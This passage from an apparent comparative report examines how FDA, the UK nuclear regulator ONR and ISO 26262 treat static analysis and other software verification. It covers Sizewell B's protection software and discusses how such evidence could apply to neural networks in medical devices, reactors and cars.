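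FDA has a stronger power through inspection. It may inspect a pump factory before clearing a device and withhold clearance if the manufacturer has broken binding rules on quality management. FDA justified these inspections by citing a "dramatic increase" since 2003 in the most serious class of pump recalls. Starting in November 2011, it inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers, and it later reported that inspection findings had improved. Better findings do not necessarily mean fewer software faults, and FDA's summary gives no recall figures for the years after the initiative began.

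### Known defects and dosing formulas

FDA is much more specific about defects that a manufacturer knows about but has not fixed. Suppose the manufacturer of the pump in the earlier example leaves in the overflow that produces a negative flow rate at high doses. FDA recommends that the submission contain the following:

- a description of the symptom, here a negative flow rate, and of how it appears
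- the location of the fault in the code
- a description of how to fix it
- a search of the rest of the code for the same mistake
- evidence from a coupling analysis, which identifies every part of the software that uses the faulty code
- an explanation of why the fault could not cause harm, with any plans for correcting it.

FDA's example of the search is a loop that runs one step past the end of a list of stored values. The manufacturer should then provide evidence that it checked every such list in the program. For this overflow, the manufacturer could not honestly supply the last item FDA asks for, so it would have to correct the code.

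A reviewer can check each of these items, which makes the list more demanding than the sentence on static analysis. But the list is written for defects that have a location in the code. Suppose a pump contains a neural network that adjusts the flow rate, and the network responds badly to patients with a very fast heartbeat. The manufacturer can describe the symptom but, as with the pedestrian detector, cannot point to a faulty line. It would have to test the network on other groups of patients instead of searching the code for similar mistakes. It could still do the coupling analysis, because ordinary code receives the network's output, but that analysis would not explain why the output was wrong.

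For pumps that recommend doses, the FDA also asks the manufacturer to supply each dosing algorithm in symbolic form, define all its parameters and identify those the user can change. The manufacturer should also justify the algorithm for the intended patients with clinical data or other evidence, and show that the pump calculates it correctly. The first part of this request is easy to meet for the dose formula in the earlier example, which has three inputs and one constant, all with obvious meanings.

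A manufacturer can meet this request for a neural network only in a literal sense. A small network with five inputs, two layers of 20 units and one output has 561 weights and other constants. The manufacturer could print the whole calculation but could define most of the 561 numbers only as values fixed by training. A doctor who read the printout could not tell whether the recommended dose was sensible.

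The request for clinical data does not have this problem, because a trial can compare the recommended doses with what patients needed, whatever produced the recommendations. A manufacturer could also offer proofs about the weights in place of a readable formula, such as the one relating blood pressure to infusion rate described earlier. These would give the reviewer some of what a formula provides, but the FDA does not request them in its pump guidance.

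### Static analysis in the cybersecurity guidance

FDA now names static analysis for many devices besides pumps. Its current guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which FDA finalized in February, covers devices with cybersecurity risk in general. For vulnerability testing, FDA recommends that manufacturers provide details and evidence of "static and dynamic code analysis", including checks for passwords that are written into the code or easy to guess. It also recommends evidence of fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds the software malformed or unexpected inputs, and of an analysis of the components inside the compiled program.

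Again, the FDA specifies no tool or pass mark, but it is more specific about what manufacturers should report. They should state who did the testing and how independent the testers were of the developers. If an outside company tested the device, the submission should include that company's original report. Manufacturers should also assess the findings and give reasons for any they leave unresolved or postpone. After release, they should repeat security testing at regular intervals, such as yearly.

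The original report matters because of silent failures like those that Tang and colleagues found with Semgrep. The FDA accepts that a manufacturer may leave an ordinary fault in place if it is rare and has little effect, but a rare fault deserves more attention in a security review because an attacker may be able to trigger it deliberately.

The February 2026 version of FDA's cybersecurity guidance mainly updated the legal references, because FDA had moved to new quality management rules that rely on the international standard ISO 13485 (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). Those rules are binding, and they require a manufacturer to have procedures for verifying that its design meets its requirements. The guidance's recommendations on how to do this are not binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*,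 2026).

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds more specific legal duties for manufacturers of "cyber devices", which are broadly devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale. They must also maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, make updates available, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components.

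In Section 524B, Congress required reasonable assurance of security without mentioning static analysis, and FDA named the analyses it considers good evidence of that security. The arrangement for pumps is the same, except that the binding requirement is mainly to match the overall safety of an older pump, rather than to secure the software in particular.

A device that contains a neural network can also be a cyber device, but the recommended code analysis would reveal little about the network's decisions, for the reasons given earlier.

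### Special controls for AI devices

The FDA has binding rules for the evidence behind many AI devices. It sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices are in class II, the middle one. When the FDA authorises the first device of a new type in this class, it issues a regulation that defines the type and sets special controls that every later device of that type has to meet.

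Section 892.2080 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers software that analyses scans and alerts a specialist to urgent cases, such as a suspected stroke. Section 886.1100 covers software that examines photographs of the retina for signs of disease. The FDA authorised the first device of each type in 2018. The table gives each section's main requirements for evidence.

| Subject | Triage software for scans | Retinal diagnostic software |
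|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | detailed description of inputs, outputs, major components and limitations | "full characterization of technical parameters" |
| Performance | test results for the software alone, and evidence that it provides effective triage | sensitivity, specificity and predictive values for each condition reported |
| Patient groups and equipment | enough cases to calculate results for important groups of patients and types of image | variation caused by different operators and cameras |
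| Statistics | confidence intervals for those groups | confidence intervals for every measure, and a justification for treating several images of one patient as independent |
| Software documents | hazard analysis, requirements, design, and test results with pass and fail criteria | hazard analysis, security process and measures for handling component failures |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the software identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. The predictive values are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct.

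These two regulations specify kinds of tests and reports. Neither requires static analysis of the surrounding code or any analysis of the trained weights, such as a robustness proof or a measure of neuron coverage. The closest requirement is a description of the algorithm, but a manufacturer can describe the network's layers and the purpose of each major component without providing evidence of which image features the network learned to use.

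The required testing could still expose some learned faults. The triage regulation lists clinically relevant confounders as one basis for choosing patient groups. These are things that accompany the disease and can distort the results, such as the chest drain in the earlier collapsed-lung example.

Neither regulation sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. FDA decides during review whether the results are good enough for the intended use. Its regulations do set numerical minimums for some other devices. Manufacturers of certain continuous glucose monitors, which can send readings to an insulin pump, must show with 95 percent confidence that more than 85 percent of low readings are within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a reference blood test. The blood test gives a reasonably exact value to compare with each reading. Retinal photographs have no equivalent reference because specialists may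 disagree about the same image. The sensitivity needed also depends on the disease.

FDA has evidently been willing to require particular kinds of evidence from manufacturers when it could define that evidence for a narrow type of device. The pump recommendation covers everything from simple feeding pumps to insulin pumps, which may be one reason FDA left it flexible.

### The draft guidance on AI devices

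In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices generally, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and how they developed it, explain where the training and test data came from, and report performance for relevant groups of patients. It also covers monitoring after release. The appendices give advice on testing whether people can use the device correctly and include an example model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

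These recommendations deal with the learned component much more directly than the pump guidance does. A reviewer who knows which hospitals supplied the training images and how people labelled them can check that the test images came from somewhere else and judge how reliable the labels are. But the draft concentrates on data, performance and communication with users, and it does not give analysis of the weights the same role that the pump guidance gives static analysis of code.

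The text is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which lists documents it intends to publish if resources permit.

### Changes to a cleared device

A manufacturer that retrains a network may create a device with different strengths and faults from the one the FDA cleared. A significant change normally requires a new submission, which makes frequent retraining slow and expensive. Manufacturers can avoid new submissions by using a predetermined change control plan, which the law firm Knobbe Martens describes as documentation of the changes a manufacturer will make and how it will assess them.

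FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance covers all the main routes to the US market and explains which changes still require a new submission.

Suppose a company makes a neural network that detects collapsed lungs, and plans to adapt it later to a new model of X-ray machine. In its original submission, the company describes this change and the images it will use for retraining. It commits to a separate set of test images, the measures it will calculate and the minimum acceptable results. It also assesses the risks, such as worse performance on older machines. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Later, the company retrains the network and tests it. If the new version meets the agreed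 criteria, the company can release it without another submission. The company cannot use the plan to release a version that fails the tests, or one that also detects pneumonia if the plan did not include that change.

Such a plan specifies a procedure and a pass mark, which the sentence on static analysis does not. The manufacturer proposes both for its own device, so FDA does not have to find one method that suits every network. A company could propose a robustness proof as one of the checks, but it would have little reason to unless a reviewer asked for it.

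The plan's quality depends heavily on the test images. A manufacturer that tests every new version on the same set may gradually select versions that happen to do well on those images, even if nobody trains on them. With ten releases a year, this could become a serious problem. So the plan needs to explain how the manufacturer will replace or add to the test set, and the FDA has to judge that explanation before it sees any results.

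### The evidence behind cleared devices

Studies suggest that the published evidence for AI devices already on the market is often thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public documents for 903 devices. The documents reported clinical performance studies for 56 percent of the devices and stated explicitly that there had been none for 24 percent. Of the devices with a study, 29 percent had results by sex and 23 percent by age group.

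*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 691 devices cleared up to 2023. About 47 percent of the public summaries omitted the study design, and more than 95 percent lacked patient demographics.

These figures cover only public documents, and FDA's reviewers see much more. A manufacturer may have calculated results by age and left them out of its summary. Some of the devices also perform tasks, such as improving image quality, for which a manufacturer can supply adequate evidence without a study of patients. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the public documents and whatever the companies will provide, so it may be unable to tell whether either network works on children or with the hospital's own scanners. The example summary in FDA's draft AI guidance, which includes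 a model card, would help if manufacturers adopted it.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 authorised devices. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Recalls were more frequent among devices without reported clinical validation.

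That association does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls, because the two groups of devices may differ in other ways, such as how widely hospitals use them. Recalls also cover faults in ordinary code, which static analysis might have found. They are a poor measure of the network's own errors, which are easier to overlook than a pump that shuts down in the middle of an infusion. If a network misses a collapsed lung, a doctor may find it an hour later and never report the software.

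## What the ONR asks of reactor protection software and of AI

ONR gives its inspectors much more detail about static analysis than FDA gives pump manufacturers. ONR is mainly concerned here with software such as that in reactor protection systems, which monitor a reactor and shut it down when measurements leave the safe range. FDA had 56,000 reports of pump problems to learn from, but a reactor protection system may wait years before it has to act, and its faults should be found before then.

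### Principle ESS.27

ONR inspectors judge safety cases against a set of safety assessment principles. In the 2014 edition, principle ESS.27 applies when a system's reliability depends significantly on software. Traditional reliability calculations combine the known failure rates of parts, and software has no such rates.

Under the principle, the demonstration has two parts. The first, production excellence, means showing that the developer built the system well, from the first specification to commissioning on site. The evidence includes good design practice, modern quality management and a test programme that checks every function. In the second, independent confidence-building, a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, the development process and the tests.

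Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. A careful developer can misread a requirement and then test the software against the same misreading. An outside team may notice the mistake, but it can't examine everything, so it relies on the developer to leave few faults. ONR may expect less from one part when the case for the other is stronger, as long as both are sound.

ESS.27 calls for dynamic testing, highly recommends statistical testing, and otherwise leaves the independent team to carry out a "searching analysis" of the final system. It does not mention static analysis, which ONR names for both parts in the inspectors' guide to the principle. ONR can therefore change the method by revising the guide, without changing the principle. The guide's next major review is due in December 2026.

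### How deep the analysis goes

ONR puts systems into three classes by the importance of their safety functions, and expects deeper analysis for the more important classes. The table combines ONR's examples of static analysis with the failure probabilities it accepts, meaning the chances that a system fails when the plant needs it.

| Class | Examples of static analysis | Claim ONR initially accepts | Strongest claim it allows |
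|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (lowest) | design review | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | the above, plus control flow and data flow analysis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 (highest) | all the above, plus boundary value analysis, formal inspections and run-time error behaviour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Control flow analysis maps the order in which statements can run and finds code that can never run or loops that never end. Data flow analysis finds variables the program reads before setting them. If the infusion pump's dose calculation were class 1 software, the analysis would also have to cover run-time errors, such as its division by zero and overflow.

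A design review, however, may involve only engineers reading documents. "Static analysis" therefore covers almost as wide a range for ONR as for FDA, but a nuclear operator can tell roughly how thorough the analysis must be, while a pump manufacturer has to work that out with the reviewer.

### Who does the analysis, and with what

ONR expects the independent analysis to use a tool of proven design that differs from the designers' tools. Running the designers' tool again would mostly miss the same faults. Lipp and colleagues' tests support using a different tool, since their best combinations of tools found many more vulnerabilities than any single tool.

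The tool also needs qualification, and how much it needs depends on the damage it could do to the software and on whether another step would catch its mistakes. A qualification covers one version of the tool, so after an update someone has to at least assess what changed. ONR also warns that some tools report only one example of each type of error. A harmless example could hide a dangerous one, so someone has to check for others.

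The independent team should work on the finished product, after the manufacturer has completed its own checks and repairs. Otherwise a late change could introduce a fault that nobody outside the company examines. For class 1 systems, ONR also says that people independent of the checking team should justify that team's choice of checks.

Class 1 systems need a further check because the compiler may make mistakes when it translates source code into the machine code that the processor runs. ONR therefore expects the machine code to be translated back into a form that can be compared with the specification. The stated purpose is to guard against erroneous or unwanted code, which would include code inserted deliberately.

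### Code written for analysis

ONR also expects developers to avoid programming techniques that static analysis handles badly. Two examples are recursion, where part of a program calls itself, and dynamic storage allocation, where the program requests memory as it runs. ONR objects to dynamic storage allocation because a tool cannot check whether memory will overflow or one variable will overwrite another. ONR defines a "safe subset" of a programming language partly as the instructions suited to static analysis.

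Other rules have a similar effect. Every loop should have a declared maximum number of passes, which would remove the false alarm about the pump's running total described earlier. Loops and conditions should be nested no more than four deep. Class 1 and 2 programs should generally run in a fixed sequence, without interrupts, which pause one piece of code to run another. Each module should have one clear function.

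These rules help explain why static analysis is workable for protection software, though developers lose some convenience. A tool that can't fully analyse every program can still check the important properties of programs that avoid the hard cases. FDA sets no such restrictions for pumps, so a manufacturer can write code its own analyser handles poorly and still submit the report.

### When the checks find faults

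If the independent team finds a significant number of errors, ONR treats this as evidence against the production process. The operator has to correct the errors, re-examine that process, establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. FDA's analysts found 45 unreported errors in one device already on the market, and a similar result for a protection system would put its whole safety case in doubt.

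Weaknesses in production call for compensating activities that address the specific gap. For example, if a supplier never ran static analysis, the operator could commission it. That analysis would not also count as the independent check. The independent check should differ from the compensating analysis, but a second static analysis with another tool may be different enough.

An operator can depart from any of this with a justification. ONR also expects an explanation of why further measures would not be reasonably practicable. For purpose-built systems, it encourages operators to discuss the techniques early and settle them for the whole project, so that a developer does not find out five years in that the inspector wanted different ones. An important new safety technique can still be a reason to revisit the choice.

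### Why the limit is 1 in 10,000

The earlier statistical calculation shows why a claim stronger than 1 in 10,000 would be hard to test. Separately, copies of a program do not protect against its faults. An identical spare will probably still work when a pump motor wears out, but if an unusual combination of inputs makes one computer fail, an identical computer that receives the same inputs will fail too.

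A plant that needs greater reliability therefore has to combine different systems. Suppose two systems each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in a million. But if the second system also fails on a tenth of the demands where the first fails, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Whether two complex computer systems are independent in this sense "remains an open question despite significant research", according to ONR. Different teams can misunderstand the same requirement or get the same difficult case wrong. Where a single computer system is not reliable enough, ONR normally expects a simple hardware system as the backup. In its assessment of the Rolls-Royce small reactor, ONR welcomed a hardwired protection system independent of the main one.

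### The Sizewell B protection system

Sizewell B, which began supplying electricity in 1995, was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system. The main published account of the system's static analysis is *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993). *Fallstudie* (Ulbrich, 2024), a German university lecture, summarises that work and related papers.

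The reactor has two protection systems. The primary system runs on computers from Westinghouse, the American company that designed the reactor, and the secondary system uses analogue circuits without software. The primary system has four replicated channels, kept in separate places, that vote on whether to shut the reactor down. It can tolerate the failure of one channel while engineers work on another, but a software fault could affect all four.

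The primary system's software had about 100,000 lines. According to Ulbrich, four organisations checked it in five ways:

- NNC, an engineering company, reviewed the development documents, source code and data.
- Nuclear Electric, the operator, compared the design with the system requirements.
- TA Consultancy Services analysed the source code with a set of tools called MALPAS.
- Nuclear Electric compared the source code with the machine code.
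- Rolls-Royce and Associates ran about 55,000 randomly generated tests.

The checks took an estimated 250 person-years, and Westinghouse had already spent about as much. If all 55,000 tests passed and resembled real demands, they would be enough to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands with 99 percent confidence, but Ulbrich does not report their results.

#### The MALPAS analysis

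Researchers at Britain's defence ministry had developed MALPAS, which works on its own simplified language, so the analysts first had to translate the source code into that language. This was difficult because the language has no pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The coding rules had already restricted the use of pointers, and the analysts replaced the remaining ones, mostly automatically but sometimes by hand.

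They then analysed the program one procedure at a time, starting with procedures that called no others. When they analysed a procedure that called others, they replaced the called procedures with suitable stand-ins. This kept each step small enough for the tool and for the person reading its output.

For each procedure, MALPAS calculated a formula relating the outputs to the inputs, and an analyst compared the formula with the specification. For the pump with the mistyped multiplier, the formula would have been something like dose × weight × 6 / concentration, and the analyst would have seen from the specification that the 6 should be 60.

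The analysts also wrote down what had to be true before and after each procedure ran, and tried to prove it with MALPAS. The work was laborious. The requirements and the design specification differed in how much detail they gave, so the analysts had to combine them. Some expressions were too complicated for the tool to simplify until someone rewrote them. A manual of about 200 pages described how to do the analysis, and the analysts reviewed each other's work.

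The analysis produced about 2,000 comments. Ulbrich gives the percentages in each category, from which the approximate numbers follow.

| Outcome | Share of comments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible malfunction of the protection system | none | 0 |
| Change to the requirements or specification | 40% | 800 |
| Non-critical change to the source code | 8% | 160 |
| No change needed | 52% | 1,040 |

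Five times as many comments led to changes in the documents as in the code. The code was often right where the specification was wrong or unclear. Static analysis of this kind is therefore partly a review of the specification, and it needs a detailed specification to work from.

It is hard to say whether the effort was worthwhile. FDA's analysts found more than 100 defects in a medical device in 210 person-hours. The Sizewell checks took roughly two thousand times as many person-hours, and the MALPAS analysis found no dangerous fault. But the operator also had to show that dangerous faults were unlikely, and a search that finds none is useful evidence of that only if it is thorough. Westinghouse's own careful work might have produced equally safe software without the analysis, and one reactor isn't enough evidence to tell.

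#### Comparing the source code with the memory chips

The MALPAS analysis dealt with source code, so it would not have found a mistake by the compiler. D. J. Pavey and L. A. Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric developed a way to check the machine code stored in the system's memory chips. The original source cannot be recovered from machine code, because the compiler discards information, so they translated both the source code and the machine code into the MALPAS language. From the source code they derived statements of what each piece of the program should achieve, then used MALPAS to try to prove that the machine code achieved it.

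The comparison found 11 discrepancies, one of which was a serious compiler defect. The results leaked out without official publication, according to Ulbrich, who takes the number from a 2001 doctoral thesis. If the number is right, the comparison found a kind of fault that no analysis of the source code could have revealed, which is a good argument for ONR's present expectation that someone check the machine code of every class 1 system.

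The proof also had gaps. The MALPAS language had only one integer type, whereas the program used 8-, 16- and 32-bit integers. If the compiler had stored a 32-bit integer in 16 bits, the comparison could have missed the error unless an analyst had added the size distinction by hand. The simple programming language helped, but the method might have failed altogether if the compiler had heavily rearranged the program to make it faster. ONR now expects any such optimisation to be simple and provably correct.

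#### The dispute over reliability

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, had refused to let the primary system's software operate until Nuclear Electric made an acceptable safety case. In an answer to Parliament (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), a minister said the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. These requirements are recognisably an early version of ESS.27. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes the inspectorate's "special case procedure" for such software.

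Government advisers still worried that software this complex would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system might not cover every failure (*Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety*, The Independent, 1992). The inspectorate asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending this backup as a "prudent" measure. Nuclear Electric denied that it was inadequate.

The British Computer Society followed with an open letter. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society considered it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification. The society also suggested upgrading the secondary system. A Nuclear Electric manager replied that the safety case did not depend on the software functioning perfectly. The inspectorate thought it was already examining every safety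 issue the letter raised, and the company saw no need for changes (Hansard, 1993).

The reliability figures support the manager's reply. The two systems together had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. Ulbrich gives a target of 1 in 10,000 for the primary system, but ONR says the safety case typically used 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. Even after all the checking, the assumed failure rate for the software was ten times that for the simple circuits. Multiplying the two rates gives the required 1 in 10 million, but this was valid only because the secondary system was simple hardware and so unlikely to share the software's faults.

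In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), an official study group later reported that recent British experience had been very expensive given the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted. This almost certainly refers to Sizewell B. The group still thought computers could improve safety, and it did not conclude that nuclear plants should avoid them. It recommended simpler designs, more attention from the earliest stages to how safety would be demonstrated, and better specification of requirements, since mistakes in requirements generally do the most harm. It also wanted the organisations involved to record what they had learned at Sizewell before people forgot it.

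The method stayed in use despite criticism of its cost. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins planned to use MALPAS on protection software for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool. The plan included a trial analysis to define the methods, which fits ONR's expectation that operators show that a technique is adequate before relying on it.

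### Instruments whose makers keep the code secret

Nuclear sites also use many commercial instruments containing software, such as sensors, relays and valve positioners. ONR calls them smart devices. Their makers usually design them for general industrial use and regard the code as commercially sensitive. A nuclear operator that buys a few dozen may have little power to demand the code.

ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code for every class of system, but the consequences of failing to get it depend on the class. For a class 3 device, the operator may be able to rely on a broader set of other checks, such as extra dynamic testing. For class 2, statistical testing may replace static analysis once all reasonable attempts to get the code have failed. For class 1, ONR's example list includes both static analysis and statistical testing. Other evidence can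 include records of previous use and independent certification, but a certificate needs supporting evidence.

Suppose the maker of a pressure switch refuses to release its code, and the operator wants to claim that the switch fails on no more than 1 demand in 100. By the calculation given earlier, 459 tests without a failure would support the software's part of that claim with 99 percent confidence. This is manageable because a calibrated gauge can provide the correct answer for each test. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would require about a hundred times as many tests, and access to the code would be far more valuable for a device the operator relies on that heavily.

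Some suppliers do cooperate. The energy company EDF used the Polyspace analysis tools when it replaced obsolete hardware instruments at its power stations with software-based ones. According to MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, the tools helped prove that supplier software was free of run-time errors and demonstrate as few as 0.07 defects per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have about an even chance of containing no defects. MathWorks sells the tools, and the figure means little without knowing what counted as a defect.

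### AI used to build the safety case

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the consultation draft of the next edition, covers the use of AI in writing safety cases. The owner of the case should oversee AI-generated material closely enough to be sure it suits its purpose. If AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis, the case should make this clear to the reader. These provisions do not cover AI that helps to run or protect a reactor.

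One likely use of a language model is to review code or sort an analyser's warnings. The existing rules on tools would make this difficult for important software. Qualification applies to one version of a tool, but the company behind an online model may change it at any time, so the operator would need a fixed version. Under these rules, the independent team's tool should also differ from the designers' tools. If the designers wrote the code with a language model's help and the independent team reviewed it with the same model, both might overlook the same mistake. Using two models from different companies would be safer, though much of their training text may be the same.

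ONR's draft still lets operators depart from the principles if they can assure inspectors that the result is equally safe. There is pressure to use this flexibility to save money. *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025) reports that a government taskforce found the UK regulator well respected but the regulatory system widely seen as slow, inefficient and costly. Bishop, who has long worked on the assurance of nuclear control systems, thinks some of the criticism is valid.

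### Applying the two parts to a learned component

The inspectors' guide has no provisions for machine learning, but it offers a precedent for covering a new technology. Some electronic circuits contain no software in the usual sense, although engineers design them in a language much like a programming language. ONR tells inspectors to treat these circuits like software because the design process is similarly complex. That argument would be weaker for a neural network, since nobody writes its decision rules in any language.

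Suppose an operator proposes a neural network that uses readings from ten sensors to predict whether a cooling pump is about to fail. ONR would probably first ask why the plant needs it, because operators have to justify using any computer in a safety system. If a simple switch that trips at a fixed temperature would do the same job, the network would add needless complexity.

The network's code would comply well with most of ONR's coding rules. It performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions, uses a fixed amount of memory and needs no recursion. A sound analyser could probably show that nothing overflows. But the rules on clear names and recognisable equations would be as hard to satisfy usefully as FDA's request for a pump's dosing formula.

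For class 1 systems, ONR expects tests to cover the paths through the program. Whether a neural network could meet this expectation would depend on how its code is written, even if its decisions stayed the same. If a programmer writes each unit's max(0, *x*) as a choice between two branches, a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, too many to test. If the programmer instead uses a processor instruction that calculates the maximum directly, the same network has one path, and a single test covers it.

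Production excellence would depend heavily on the specification, which ONR expects to be unambiguous and comprehensive from the earliest stages. The operator could specify parts of the pump monitor's behaviour, for example that a higher bearing temperature should never make the network less likely to raise the alarm. But a camera system that looks for cracks in pipes would have the same problem as the pedestrian detector, because nobody can define a crack in terms of pixels. The analysts at Sizewell spent much of their time comparing formulas with a specification, which they could not have done for the crack detector.

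The independent team could still try to prove the temperature property from the weights. Using a different verification tool from the developer's seems worthwhile, given how often tools in the 2026 competition gave wrong answers. The team could also run its own statistical tests on data the developer had never seen. ONR wants especially thorough demonstrations for new and unproven techniques. For now, this would count against saliency maps and most other interpretability methods, which have a weaker record than proofs about small networks.

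ONR would need to rethink two of its rules for neural networks. The first requires the operator to question the whole production process if the independent checks find many faults. But developers expect a network to make some mistakes, and a crack detector that is right 99 percent of the time will make hundreds of errors in a large test. The operator and ONR would have to agree beforehand on an acceptable error rate and on which errors point to a deeper problem. The second rule, about checking the finished product, is hard to apply to a network that continues to learn in service, because it is never finished. An operator could solve this by freezing the weights and repeating the independent checks after each retraining, but this would be expensive.

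Writing code so that it is easy to analyse could carry over more directly. A regulator could restrict networks in safety systems to small ones with a few physically meaningful inputs and operations that verification tools handle well. Such restrictions mainly inconvenience the programmer when applied to ordinary code, but they may make networks less accurate, as with the image classifiers whose developers trained them to make proofs easier. A restricted pump monitor might lose little accuracy, but a restricted crack detector could miss more cracks, and the rule would then have made the plant less safe.

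An operator might avoid most of these problems by claiming very little reliability for the network. ONR applies ESS.27 to safety systems only when the claimed failure probability is below about 3 in 10. If the pump monitor is only an extra warning and the safety case assumes that it misses at least 3 failing pumps in 10, the operator would need much less evidence for it, and simple hardware could provide the main protection. An operator might then combine three monitors that each miss 3 failures in 10 and claim that together they miss fewer than 3 in 100, which would be true if they failed independently. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of such combinations and to allow a total claim of no better than about 1 in 10.

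## What ISO 26262 and vehicle rules ask of code and of learned driving functions

Carmakers and their suppliers apply ISO 26262 themselves, often with an outside assessor but with no equivalent of ONR's inspectors. They work mainly from tables that list methods and grade each one by the risk involved.

### How a method table works

The grades depend on the ASIL, so a developer has to work that out first. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook for users of the company's design tools, explains that the developer rates each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity, from 1 to 3, is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure, from 1 to 4, is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability is also rated from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people could rarely avoid the harm. In effect, the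 developer adds the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a motorway for no reason. The injuries could be fatal (3), cars are often on motorways (4), and a following driver would usually avoid a collision (2). The total is 9, so the software that could cause this fault has to meet ASIL C.

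Part 6 of the standard lists 14 methods for verifying a software unit, which is a piece of a program small enough to test on its own. The table shows nine of them.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Control flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Data flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
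| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analyses based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |

"++" means "highly recommended", "+" means "recommended", and "o" means that ISO makes no recommendation for or against the method. The grades come from Ansys' copy of the table. Black Duck's *Meeting ISO 26262 Guidelines with the Black Duck Portfolio* (2024), a paper from a company that sells code-analysis tools, gives the same grades for all 14 methods.

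ISO uses "static code analysis" more narrowly here than most people do. A footnote gives as examples searching for patterns that match known faults and checking compliance with coding guidelines. These are the two weakest of the four techniques described earlier, yet they have the highest grade at every ASIL. Abstract interpretation, which can prove that an overflow never happens, is only "recommended", even for software whose failure could easily kill someone. Formal verification has the same grade at ASIL C and D and no grade at A or B. Cost is a likely reason, since any developer can buy and run a rule checker but few have staff who can write formal specifications.

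The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 highly recommended static code analysis only for ASIL B, C and D, according to *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, a page by the tool vendor Verifysoft. The 2018 edition extended that recommendation to ASIL A.

The row on abstract interpretation is also easier to satisfy than it looks. ISO's footnote describes the method broadly enough to include ordinary data flow analysis and does not require the analysis to be sound. Black Duck lists the row as "abstract representation" and offers Coverity for it, though Coverity's makers accept that it misses some real errors. A developer could therefore claim to have used this method without being able to rule out any class of defect.

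### What "highly recommended" requires

No single method in this table is compulsory, because all 14 unit-verification methods have letters (1a, 1b, 1c and so on). ISO treats lettered entries as alternatives, and the developer has to use "an appropriate combination of methods", whether or not those methods are in the table. If entries have plain numbers (1, 2, 3), the developer should use every method that ISO recommends for the ASIL, and needs a rationale to substitute one that is not listed.

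Developers should prefer the methods with higher grades, and must explain why the combination they choose satisfies the requirement that the table supports. Among other things, that requirement calls for evidence that the unit meets its specification, contains no unintended functions and has enough memory and processing time. The developer of an ASIL D brake controller could in principle leave out static code analysis and still comply with ISO 26262. But using the listed methods is easier, because ISO accepts a rationale based on them as sufficient, while a developer who uses something else has to construct the whole argument.

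NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* shows how a company uses this freedom. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for cars, goes through the standard's requirements for software written in Ada and SPARK, two programming languages designed for high reliability. ISO recommends pair programming, in which two people write code together, at every ASIL. NVIDIA does not require it because its engineers live in different places, often work from home and write code at different speeds.

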